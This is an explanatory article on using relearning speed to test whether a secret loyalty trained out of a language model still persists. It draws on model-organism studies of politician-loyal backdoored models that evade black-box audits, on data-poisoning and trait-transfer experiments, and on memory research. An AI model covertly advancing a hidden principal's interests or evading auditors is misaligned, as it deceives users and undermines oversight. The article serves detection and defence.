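# Relearning speed as evidence that a removed loyalty remains in an AI model

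## Loyal models, removal and the relearning test

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so whoever controls the training can influence how the model talks, what it knows and whose side it takes. A company could train a model to steer customers towards its own products, or someone inside the company could secretly train it to favour a particular politician. A new owner, or a security team that has found out, may later want the favouritism gone and will train the model further until it no longer shows.

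A relearning test checks whether a removed loyalty remains in a model. The tester trains the model a little further on examples of the old behaviour and counts how many it needs before the behaviour returns. If a loyalty took tens of thousands of examples to install and returns after fifty, most of it may have remained in the weights, or the behaviour may be easy to teach to any model of that kind. Researchers do not seem to have published a relearning test on a model trained to be loyal to a particular party, so most of the evidence comes from other things they have tried to train out of models, such as backdoors and dangerous knowledge.

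### Principals and loyalties

A principal is the person or organisation whose interests a model serves. There is usually nothing wrong with a model having one. An AI agent that negotiates a purchase, for example, should serve the buyer who sent it and keep the buyer's price limit from the seller. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) is a benchmark for this ordinary loyalty. Each item gives the agent a task and private facts about its principal, then puts it in conversation with a counterparty. *Loyal Agents* (2026) treats this loyalty as a training goal, but does not count an agent that refuses to share anything as loyal, because it leaves the principal's task undone.

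For removal, it is useful to define a loyalty more narrowly, as a trained tendency to favour one principal's interests beyond what the untrained model would do. A loyalty may be open or secret. In the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Their examples of such actors include an adversary state and an executive at an AI company. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) treat open and secret loyalties as separate risks, the open kind being an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders. A relearning test works the same way for both kinds, but with a secret loyalty the tester may not know which principal to test for.

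A loyalty can take several forms in one model. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a forum essay, lists three: the model promotes the principal's interests; it works better, or with fewer scruples, on tasks it believes come from the principal; or it overestimates the principal's character and trustworthiness. Training aimed at one of these could leave the others intact. The essay also distinguishes serving a principal from sharing the principal's aims. If a principal cares about animal welfare, a model trained to care about it too will advance the principal's interests for as long as the principal holds that view. A model loyal to the principal would drop the cause when the principal did, and only that model has a loyalty in the sense used here.

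An outside observer can mistake either political bias or a backdoor for loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank the three by sophistication. A model with a systematic political bias leans the same way in every relevant conversation (their example is sentiment in favour of the Chinese Communist Party), so an evaluator can find the bias by asking enough politically sensitive questions. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write normal code until it meets a certain phrase, then write code with a security hole. A model with what Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. It pursues its principal's goals across all sorts of situations and chooses its own means.

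This ranking rests on the difference between a trained behaviour and a trained goal, which matters more for relearning than anything else in the taxonomy. Joe Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that someone who plants a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the response at training time, whereas someone who plants a loyalty fixes only a general goal, "advance X's interests", and the model works out which action would serve it in each new context. To do this, the model has to represent who X is and what X wants, recognise when a situation bears on those interests, and choose how to act. If the loyalty is secret, the model also has to judge the risk of detection. One can write out a trained behaviour in full, but a trained goal also affects what the model does in situations that nobody put in the training data. A tester who wants to know whether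 a goal has come back therefore has to look beyond the examples used to bring it back.

Banerjee and Aarne think that a backdoor differs from a sophisticated loyalty mainly in the capability of the model. The same tampering with training data might produce a simple bias in a weak model and autonomous scheming in a strong one. They judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for such scheming, but expected that this could change soon. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that models already meet, or very nearly meet, a less demanding requirement, which is that they can understand a principal's goal and take on the loyalty roughly as intended.

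In practice, the cases do not fit neatly into categories. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, its authors' summary of their position paper, uses two scales instead. Activation breadth ranges from responding to a single password to continuously monitoring every conversation for opportunities to act. Action breadth ranges from producing one fixed output to doing whatever the model judges most useful to the principal. A classic backdoor is narrow on both scales. The summary also includes an example from a deployed product. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from what the model knew about its own origins. If so, the model favoured a principal without anyone having intended it to, and a developer who trained the behaviour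 away would face the same uncertainty about what was left.

### The Lamerton and Roger models

The most concrete documented examples of loyal models are small research models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what safety researchers call model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault so that others can test methods against it. They started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of open-weight chat models, using versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each finished model is loyal to one politician. It encourages a user to act only when the user shows extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

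Lamerton and Roger place this behaviour between a fixed-trigger backdoor and a full secret loyalty. It occurs only under a narrow condition and provides only a narrow kind of help. But no fixed string triggers it, and the model has to compose a reply that suits the conversation.

They measured the loyalty with three numbers, and a relearning test on a model of this sort would need all of them. The activation rate is the share of conversations in which the loyalty appears when the condition is present and the conversation is about the right politician. Activation selectivity is one minus the share of conversations about the right politician in which the loyal behaviour appears even though the condition is absent. Principal selectivity is calculated the same way, but from conversations where the condition is present and the politician is a different one.

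| Model size | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion weights | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion weights | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

Each activation rate was measured over 200 conversations, so the 95% interval around 70% runs from about 63% to 76%. Another language model judged the conversations. Its labels matched human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and in the other five it marked loyalty where the human did not, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower.

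The two selectivity figures are needed to show loyalty to a particular principal, because a model that had learned to encourage any extremist on behalf of any politician would also have a high activation rate. Lamerton and Roger saw something similar in a variant of the 7-billion model. Its activation rate was 77%, but its principal selectivity was only 81%, and the misfires clustered on politicians whose politics resembled the intended principal's. They suggest that this model had learned loyalty to a category of politician. Anyone who brings back a removed loyalty should therefore check that what returns is loyalty to the same principal.

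The training changed the models very little outside its narrow condition. On everyday conversations, the average divergence between their next-word predictions and the original model's was below 0.006 nats, where zero means no difference. *How to train your model organism* (2026) requires a good model organism to show the planted behaviour reliably and to stay about as capable and as natural in its outputs as the model it came from. The second requirement also matters for relearning, because a model damaged by training might learn at an unusual speed.

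Auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs mostly failed to tell the loyal models from untrained ones, though they did somewhat better when they knew who the principal was.

Two other results limit how far the 70% figure generalizes. In open-ended conversations run by an automated auditor that knew both the principal and the condition, the loyalty appeared in only 40 to 50% of runs across the three sizes, with 20 runs per size. In the same setting, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs, more than its loyal counterpart. The definition above includes the words "beyond what the untrained model would do" because a model not trained to be loyal can still give many loyal-looking answers.

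The most useful result for relearning is how much training the loyalty took to install. Lamerton and Roger used the same method to train the 7-billion-parameter model on a plain backdoor, in which a fixed sentence in the input triggers a fixed declaration of love for the politician. The backdoor was absent at about 640 training samples, common by 832 and present every time by 896. The loyalty needed the entire training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach its 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, which is reasonable given that the method was the same, though they compared only one backdoor with one kind of loyalty. Kwon had similarly argued in an essay that a loyalty should need more data than a backdoor, because the model must learn what advancing someone's interests means in many different contexts, but did not say how much more.

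### How a loyalty ends

A former principal is one that a model was trained to serve and then trained to stop serving. The simplest way for a model to acquire one is to change owners. Perplexity's *R1 1776* is a public example of something close to this. The search company took DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese developer, and trained it further to remove what it described as Chinese Communist Party censorship. The refusals that Perplexity wanted to remove amount to a political bias, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek-R1 was loyal to the Party in the fuller sense. But Perplexity was in the same position as the new owner of a loyal model, because it had weights that someone else had trained and wanted to remove one influence from them.

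A developer may also discover that an insider has planted a loyalty, and then try to remove it. Or the loyalty may fade without anyone discovering it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who inserts a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The remaining three months of ordinary training may wear it away, leaving the model with a former principal that nobody in the company has heard of.

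The remaining route is a reversed instruction, where an organisation that openly had its model favour a partner or a leader decides that it should stop. A principal can be a role as well as a person, so it matters which one the model was loyal to. When a chief executive is replaced, the predecessor becomes a former principal only if the model served them as an individual. If it served whoever holds the office, the new chief executive inherits the loyalty.

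All of these lead to more training, and a little of the mechanics helps to see what that can and cannot be expected to do. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a comparatively small set of new examples. The training program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the desired one. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way. One such move is a gradient step. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of the move:

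$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

With eight examples per batch, 80 examples make ten steps. The rule makes whatever nearby change to the weights lowers the loss, whether or not that change deletes anything. A change that blocks a behaviour just before it would occur may lower the loss as much as one that dismantles the behaviour.

From here on, "removal" means any training or editing meant to end a loyalty, whether or not it works. The main kinds work as follows.

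- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer writes or collects even-handed answers to the prompts that used to bring out the loyalty, and trains the model to reproduce them.
- In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Loyal answers get low scores.
- Unlearning methods go after the unwanted behaviour or knowledge directly, for example with gradient steps that *raise* the loss on it while a second term in the loss protects the model's other abilities.
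- In distillation, the developer trains a new model to imitate the old one's outputs on ordinary inputs, in the hope that a loyalty which never shows in those outputs will not make the crossing.

*Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability*, a speculative forum post, groups distillation with retraining on filtered data and going back to a copy of the model saved before it acquired the loyalty. These methods remove the loyalty by starting afresh, but they need clean data or a clean copy, which may not exist, and they sacrifice a lot of performance or cost a lot of money. Distillation may also pass the loyalty on. Kwon's essay describes experiments in which a model with a fondness for owls passed it to a second model through sequences of numbers alone, as long as the two shared the same base model. A preference for owls is very different from a loyalty, but the experiments show that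 a trait can pass through outputs in which no reader would see it.

The same post argues that fine-tuning might remove the model's loyalty to the named principal but leave a general readiness to serve some outside party. This is a conjecture, since the post offers no experiment. A relearning test could probe it by measuring whether the model also becomes loyal to a new principal unusually fast.

### Suppression and erasure

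When a model's loyal behaviour has stopped, the loyalty is suppressed if the structure in the weights that supported the behaviour remains, and erased if that structure is gone too. Intermediate cases are possible. A suppressed loyalty and an erased one can look the same on ordinary prompts. Banerjee and Aarne note this problem for political bias, where training on human feedback can suppress the overt bias while subtler patterns often persist.

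Perplexity's R1 1776 provides an accidental demonstration. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compares two versions of the 70-billion-weight model, one at its original numerical precision and one with each weight rounded to eight bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. The rounded version refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, while the original-precision version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was running the rounded version, but that the company had evaluated the original-precision version during development.

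Rounding a model's weights adds no knowledge of Chinese politics, so the refusals were probably still in the weights, and Perplexity's training had suppressed them too weakly to withstand the rounding. If so, this is a case of suppression in a commercial product, though of a bias rather than a loyalty. But it is only one model, and rounding is a crude test. A behaviour that stays absent after rounding could still be suppressed, only more firmly. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open problem whether anyone can remove a secret loyalty without knowing its trigger. A developer who tries will want a more deliberate way to check whether the loyalty is gone or only suppressed.

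### The relearning test and savings

The simplest form of the test requires the model after removal, a small set of examples of the old loyal behaviour (the relearning set), and a way to measure the loyalty, such as the activation rate and the two selectivities of Lamerton and Roger. The tester first measures the loyalty to confirm that it has fallen to the level of an untrained model. The tester then fine-tunes the model on the relearning set, pausing every few gradient steps to measure the loyalty again on conversations outside the set. This produces a curve of loyalty against training, which shows how much training the model needed to reach a level of loyalty fixed in advance.

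By itself that number means little. Forty steps may be fast for one behaviour and slow for another, as the gap between 896 samples and 60,000 makes plain. So the tester compares it with the training needed to learn the loyalty for the first time, and expresses the difference as savings:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{training needed to relearn}}{\text{training needed to learn first}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model that has never been loyal needs 4,000 examples to reach an activation rate of 60% for a certain politician, while a formerly loyal model needs only 600 after its loyalty is removed. The second model's savings are 1 − 600/4,000, or 0.85, meaning that it needed 85% fewer examples than the first. Savings of zero would mean that the earlier loyalty gave the model no head start, and negative savings would mean that the model had become harder to teach than one that was never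 loyal.

The fraction is meaningful only if the numerator and denominator use the same unit, whether examples or gradient steps, and the same target level, learning rate and batch size. A fair way to get the denominator is to train a comparable model to learn the loyalty now, from the same examples, especially if that model has been through the same removal training. The record of the original training is a worse source because a planted loyalty may have no record, and if there is one, the attacker will have used other data and settings. Even with a fair denominator, high savings have more than one possible explanation, since a model can keep a head start in learning a loyalty without having kept the loyalty itself.

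## Why fast recovery might or might not show a surviving loyalty

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a formerly loyal model on 50 examples and the loyalty comes back. The natural conclusion is that some of it was there all along. Written out, the argument is:

1. The loyalty returned after very little training.
2. A model with nothing left over from the old loyalty would have needed much more training.
3. Therefore something was left over from the old loyalty.

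The tester sees the fast return directly, so step 1 is safe. Step 2 is about a different model, which the tester may never have trained, and the recovery curve contains no information about it. If 50 examples would make any similar model loyal, the tester should expect a fast return whether or not anything survived. A single fast recovery is therefore weak evidence, and most of the work in a relearning test goes into supporting step 2. The conclusion is also vague, because the "something" that survived could be a loyalty to this principal or a general habit of taking sides, and it could sit anywhere in the weights.

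### Savings in the psychology of memory

Psychologists have used the same argument since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published his experiments on memory. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much less time he needed to learn them again. This method can detect a memory that is too weak to recall, and for the same reason it might also detect a loyalty that no longer shows in the model's behavior.

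In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with one subject, who first practised on 33 lists that did not count. People get better at learning nonsense syllables with practice, so without this warm-up he might have relearned a list faster even if he had forgotten it completely. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2023) lists this effect among the reasons psychologists mostly stopped using the savings method. Another reason was that the scores are unreliable if the learner has to recite the list perfectly, which a lower target such as 50% or 80% correct can fix.

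Murre and Chessa nevertheless defend the measure with a short proof. Let $L$ be the time needed to learn a list, $L_t$ the time needed to relearn it after a delay $t$, and $f(t)$ the fraction of the memory's strength that survives the delay. Assume that strength grows in proportion to study time, at a rate $\nu$. The surviving strength plus the strength gained in relearning must then equal the original strength:

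$$\nu L = \nu L f(t) + \nu L_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{L - L_t}{L} = f(t)$$

If memory strength grows in proportion to practice, savings equal the fraction of the memory that survived, regardless of how strong it was at first. That assumption fits Ebbinghaus's data very well, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for a language model. The backdoor that Lamerton and Roger trained appeared abruptly, after most of its training had produced no sign of it. Savings of 0.5 in a model therefore don't show that half of the loyalty remained.

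Removal training most closely resembles extinction. In Pavlov's conditioning experiments, an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, comes before food or a shock, and starts to respond to the tone. If the experimenter then repeatedly plays the tone with nothing after it, the response stops. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews evidence that extinction leaves the original learning in place and adds new learning on top. For example, after rabbits had learned to blink at a signal and then stopped, they relearned the response significantly faster than rabbits learned to blink at a new signal.

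Bouton also describes how an extinguished response can come back without any retraining on the pairing, either with time or when the animal returns to the cage where it first learned. In some experiments, changing the cage brought the response back even after more than 160 extinction trials. These recoveries avoid the problem with step 2, because nobody taught the animal the response again. The refusals that reappeared in Perplexity's R1 1776 after rounding also came back without retraining, and in that respect they are better evidence of suppression than a fast relearning curve would be.

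### Where the savings come from

Even when psychologists agree that something survived extinction, they disagree about where it is stored. The textbook view is that memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, points out that the simplest version of this view has trouble explaining savings. If extinction just weakened the synapses that conditioning had strengthened, nothing would remain to make relearning faster. When experimenters strengthen a synapse electrically, reverse the change and strengthen it again, the second strengthening takes as long as the first.

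Gershman's most striking case is the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its siphon more readily after training. The training also makes new contacts grow between its sensory and motor cells. Researchers used a drug to return the number of contacts to its level before training. A small amount of further training then restored the sensitivity in these slugs, but the same amount had no effect on slugs that had never been trained. That comparison strongly supports step 2, but the researchers still could not say where the memory was. Gershman proposes that part of memory is stored in molecules inside the cell.

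Guo, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Associative Memory Extinction Is Accompanied by Decayed Plasticity at Motor Cortical Neurons*, found instead that when a learned response in mice was extinguished, the changes in the motor cortex had decayed but those in the sensory cortex had persisted. The mice had learned to move their whiskers in response to an odour, almost stopped after a week without training, and recovered after one more day of it. A developer who finds no trace of the loyalty in one part of a model and declares it erased could make the same mistake as someone who looked only at the motor cortex and concluded that the memory was gone.

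A more serious problem is that savings may not come from the old memory at all. In *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023) had 40 people steer a cursor whose movement was rotated 30 degrees away from that of their hand. The participants adapted over 80 trials, used an ordinary cursor for up to 800 trials, and then met the rotation again. They adapted faster the second time, even when the 800 trials had brought their movements fully back to normal. Hadjiosif and colleagues used 60-second pauses to separate learning that fades within a minute from learning that lasts. All the savings were in the learning that fades. The lasting learning was what people still had a day later, but it came back no faster the second time, and if anything more slowly.

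A memory that fades within a minute cannot have been stored through 800 trials, so the participants had probably become faster at learning from such errors. Other work cited by Hadjiosif and colleagues found that consistent errors can raise the rate of learning up to threefold. Arm movements are very different from politics, but the experiment clearly shows that relearning can be fast without the old lasting memory re-emerging.

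### Five explanations of a fast recovery

For a formerly loyal model, there are at least five things that a fast recovery could mean.

Recovery may be fast because removal only suppressed the loyalty, which is usually the explanation a tester is looking for. In that case, a structure tied to the former principal survived, and relearning only had to weaken whatever blocked it. The head start should then be specific to that principal. The model might also resume habits that the relearning set does not contain, such as a particular way of hiding its favouritism.

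Fast recovery might also occur because a general readiness to serve some outside party survives even if the tie to this one is gone, a possibility raised in the forum post on remote influenceability. Similarly, in conditioning experiments, rabbits well trained to respond to a tone typically learn to respond to a light faster than untrained rabbits do. Weidemann and Kehoe (2003), in *Savings in classical conditioning in the rabbit*, therefore measured how quickly rabbits learned a new signal after extinction of the old one, as well as how quickly they relearned the old one. If a model has kept only this general readiness, the new owner still has a problem, but the former principal has no special advantage, because whoever fine-tunes the model next would benefit.

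It is also possible that nothing survives, and that the model relearns the loyalty quickly because pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, already gave it the necessary knowledge and skills. A large model's pretraining text includes a great deal about any well-known politician or company. The text also contains many examples of people flattering, arguing one side of a case and leaving out inconvenient facts, so the model can do these things too. Fine-tuning only has to connect these abilities to a name. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, which shows that the fine-tuning data need not openly mention that name. The experimenters prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer general questions, and filtered out every overt reference to the country. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining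 answers, including some from a different developer, still came to favour the UK.

Lamerton and Roger needed 60,000 conversations to teach a loyalty, which is evidence against this explanation. But that loyalty had to appear under one narrow condition and stay hidden otherwise, and plain favouritism probably takes much less training. So the more a tester's measure rewards simple praise of the principal, the more likely it is that any model would have passed after a few dozen examples.

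Removal may also have stopped too early, leaving the behaviour just below the level that the tester could detect. Lamerton and Roger's backdoor experiment shows how large the effect could be. If removal set a model back to where it had been after 640 samples, tests would find no backdoor, yet 192 more samples would make it common again. A fresh model needs 832, so the saving would be 77%, because removal had left most of the training in place. Hadjiosif and colleagues ran into this problem with a shorter return to the ordinary cursor. It lasted 40 trials, which earlier researchers had thought was long enough. Overall adaptation had dropped to about 5% of its earlier level, but about 25% of the lasting component remained. They call the resulting head start "apparent savings".

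The same thing can happen with language models. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small model invented facts and then trained it on other material until it had partly forgotten them. When relearning began, the model still favoured the right answers, and this preference was larger than the head start Zhou was trying to measure. The head start remained after a statistical correction for the preference, but a tester who had checked only whether the answers were right could have missed the preference.

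Finally, removal training might make a model easier to retrain in general. For instance, it could weaken earlier training that had taught the model not to take sides, so that any partisan behaviour would be easier to add. *Action selection performance of a reconfigurable basal ganglia inspired model* describes a parallel case, in which a simulated brain circuit learned to match actions to situations and then went through a period without rewards. The longer that period was, the more easily the circuit learned a new set of matches. The old learning gave no direct help, because the new matches were different.

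These explanations predict different results for other models and other behaviours. The table uses two comparison models. The never-loyal control has the same origin as the tested model and received the same removal training, but was never trained to be loyal. The other-principal control was once loyal to somebody else and went through the same removal. The tester teaches both controls loyalty to the principal under test, and also teaches the formerly loyal model an unrelated behaviour.

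| Explanation | Never-loyal control learns the loyalty | Other-principal control learns the loyalty | Formerly loyal model learns an unrelated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure tied to this principal survives | slowly | slowly | at the usual speed |
| General readiness to serve survives | slowly | fast | at the usual speed |
| Pretraining supplies the ingredients | fast | fast | at the usual speed |
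| Removal stopped just below the threshold | slowly | slowly | at the usual speed |
| Removal made retraining easier | fast | fast | fast |

A surviving structure and an incomplete removal share the same row in the table. Only a more sensitive measurement before relearning can distinguish them, such as the probability that the model assigns to loyal replies it does not choose. The difference matters in practice because more of the same removal training might complete an incomplete removal, but might only strengthen whatever is blocking an intact structure.

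The comparison in the last row can also mislead. A never-loyal model already gives even-handed answers, so removal training has less to correct and may change it less. Removal training could then make the formerly loyal model easier to retrain without doing the same for the never-loyal model, and a tester who saw the difference in learning speed would wrongly conclude that a loyalty had survived. Several explanations can also be true of the same model. Pretraining almost certainly supplies some of what any model needs to learn the loyalty, so real results will be differences of degree.

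### Slow recovery is ambiguous too

A developer cannot conclude from slow recovery alone that nothing of the loyalty survived. That conclusion assumes that a surviving structure would have brought the loyalty back fast, and Bouton's review contains counterexamples from animal learning. In fear conditioning and learned taste aversions, animals can take significantly longer to relearn a response than they took to learn it, especially after many extinction trials. In at least one such experiment, separate evidence confirmed that the original learning was still there.

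Bouton explains the slow relearning by proposing that the signal now has two meanings and the animal keeps retrieving the one from extinction. The animal relearns faster in a new place that doesn't remind it of extinction. Removal training could slow a model's relearning in the same way. Thousands of even-handed answers about a politician may build a strong opposing habit, which the relearning set has to overcome before any surviving loyalty can help. If so, the model might recover faster when the relearning examples look unlike the removal data, perhaps because they use another language or a different kind of task.

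Relearning can be slow even when the old response has not been fully removed. In Bouton's laboratory, rats that still received food on one in eight trials during extinction kept more of the old response than rats that received none. But they relearned it more slowly, because a single pairing of the cue with food no longer signalled that more would follow. A developer who trains a model to withstand relearning could likewise slow its recovery while leaving the loyalty intact.

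Slow recovery can still be good evidence of erasure if the comparison is careful. In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that either of two tones might bring sugar water. They then played one group only the first tone, without sugar, until the mice stopped responding to it. A second group also heard the first tone without sugar, but mixed in with trials where the second tone still brought sugar. Both groups later went through ordinary extinction of the second tone. When sugar returned after both tones, the first group responded to the first tone again within a few trials. The second group took about as long as when they had first learned it, and 40% of them never relearned it.

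Jeong and colleagues think that sugar arriving without the first tone erased the memory linking that tone to sugar. The mice in the second group relearned the second tone quickly, so they had not become slow learners in general. They also showed less spontaneous recovery of the old response during extinction, which is further evidence that does not depend on relearning speed. A claim that a loyalty is gone needs both a check that the model has not become slower to learn in general and evidence other than relearning speed, because slow relearning alone is as ambiguous as fast relearning.

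### Whether a dormant structure is a loyalty

When a model retains a fact, what survives is fairly clear. If someone teaches a model that an invented company has its head office in Oslo, the latent structure is whatever links that company to Oslo, and a model that never learned the link could only guess. By contrast, most of the content of a loyalty is not specific to it. The model would know who the principal is and how to write persuasively on anyone's behalf even without loyalty training. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, loyalty training adds a special status for the principal's interests when the model chooses what to do.

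The latent structure of a loyalty is therefore mainly a connection between parts that the model would have anyway. Removal could cut the connection and leave those parts in place. Loyalty training may also have improved them, for example by giving the model a more detailed picture of what helps the principal. The model would then no longer be loyal, but it would still relearn the loyalty faster than a model that had never been loyal.

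Relearning can also restore only part of a disposition. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* reports that rats quickly regained an extinguished fear of a place, but the rapid return was specific to the place where they were retrained. Favouritism that returned only in conversations much like those in the relearning set would be similarly narrow.

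Suppose the connection does survive, but something later in the model cancels its effect on every output. There is a good case that the model is still loyal. A disposition can exist without showing, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and secret loyalties are meant to stay hidden until an opportunity comes. A model might recognise a chance to help its principal, judge it too risky and answer normally. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that such deliberation could leave detectable traces inside the model even without a disloyal output. It would be odd to call that model neutral. The owner also has a practical reason to describe the model as still loyal. Companies often fine-tune their models, and if fifty examples could make a model favour its former principal again, it carries a risk that an ordinary model may not.

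The case against starts from the same comparison. A glass is fragile because a knock is enough to break it. Wet clay is not fragile, although firing it in a kiln would make it so. Similarly, if no input can make a model favour the principal, then fine-tuning creates a loyalty rather than revealing one, because it changes the weights and so produces a different model. Enough training would make any model loyal to anyone, so if closeness to loyalty counted as loyalty, every model would be slightly loyal to everybody. The word would then not help an owner find out whom a particular model favours.

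The case against seems right for a structure that cannot affect any output. A loyalty, as defined here, is a tendency to favour someone, and a model with such a structure has no such tendency, only the remains of one. The model that holds back because the risk is too high is different, since it would act if the risk were lower. But a tester can try only a limited number of prompts and may never find one that would make it act. Fast relearning would not distinguish the two models either, because both could recover within a few steps.

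## Small models whose internal structure is known

Nobody knows what a loyalty looks like in the weights of a large language model, so a tester cannot check the weights for one. Researchers can do a similar check on small models trained on artificial languages, because they write the rules of the language and so know what a model must represent to use each one. After the model stops using a rule, they can check whether the representation is still there, and then measure how fast the model relearns the rule.

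In an early study of this kind, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. One program counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string. The researchers fine-tuned the model to count a different letter. The model seemed to lose the old ability, but fine-tuning had mostly added a small transformation on top of it, which they call a wrapper. They could often restore the old ability by deleting a few weights or taking a few gradient steps on the original data. A wrapper explains how a behaviour can return quickly, but not how long the underlying ability lasts if fine-tuning continues.

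### An artificial language with deleted rules

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long it lasts. Each sentence in their artificial language starts as a single symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols. These are the sentence's tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The main experiment has 24 possible symbols at each level, and each symbol has six interchangeable pairs that can replace it. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a finished sentence to every rule that produced it.

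The interchangeable pairs work like synonyms. "7 October" and "October 7" are different strings, but a reader who knows both formats expects the same text to follow either one. Similarly, a model that has learned this language should be in nearly the same internal state after reading any of the six pairs for a given symbol.

Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on a million batches of these sentences. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only the remaining rules. Nothing in this training penalized the deleted rules.

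To measure generation, the researchers had the model write thousands of sentences at each checkpoint and counted how often it used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, it did so half the time. To measure representation, they took a sentence, swapped one kept pair for a deleted synonym, and measured how similar the model's internal states were for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the pairs as synonyms. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a symbol from the internal state, using only kept rules. The probe could therefore succeed on deleted rules only if the model still represented them the same way as kept ones.

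The share of deleted rules fell from one half to nearly zero early in fine-tuning, first at the bottom level and last at the root. The similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. In between, the model no longer used the deleted rules in its own sentences, but when they appeared earlier in a sentence, it still predicted the remainder almost as well as the grammar allows.

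Prompting the model did not reveal the structure that remained after fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first halves of sentences from the original language, in which about half the rules were deleted ones, and let it write the rest. Nearly all the rules within the half it wrote were kept ones. Similarly, a tester could prompt a formerly loyal model with its own old propaganda and get neutral answers even though the structure behind the loyalty was intact.

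### Why the two kinds of forgetting have different speeds

Each gradient step is computed from a random batch of examples. Part of the step points the same way for every batch, and the rest is noise that varies between batches. The shared part suppresses the deleted rules, because no batch contains them. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that this part neither preserves nor damages the model's representations of those rules, and that only the noise changes them.

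Adam, the training algorithm in these experiments, rescales its steps so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however large or small the gradient is. Consider one weight over $t$ steps:

- If every step goes the same way, the moves add up and the weight travels a distance of $\eta t$.
- If each step is equally likely to go either way, most of the moves cancel. The average squared distance grows by $\eta^2$ per step and reaches $\eta^2 t$, so the typical distance is its square root, $\eta\sqrt{t}$.

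Suppose that the behaviour stops once the steady part has moved the weights by a distance $d_s$, and that the representation is lost once the noise has moved them by $d_r$. Solving for the number of steps gives:

$$\eta\, t_s = d_s \;\Rightarrow\; t_s = \frac{d_s}{\eta} \qquad\qquad \eta\sqrt{t_r} = d_r \;\Rightarrow\; t_r = \frac{d_r^2}{\eta^2}$$

The time needed to suppress the behaviour therefore scales as $1/\eta$, and the time needed to remove the representation scales as $1/\eta^2$. In an invented example, the behaviour stops after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the representation is lost after 1 million. At a tenth of that learning rate, the behaviour takes 10 times as many steps to stop (10,000), and the representation takes 100 times as many to disappear (100 million).

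Developers often remove an unwanted behaviour with a low learning rate, to protect the model's other abilities, and stop training when the behaviour stops. By then the noise has moved each weight by $\eta\sqrt{d_s/\eta} = \sqrt{\eta\, d_s}$. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduces this distance to about a third, so more of the old structure remains even though the behaviour has stopped just as completely.

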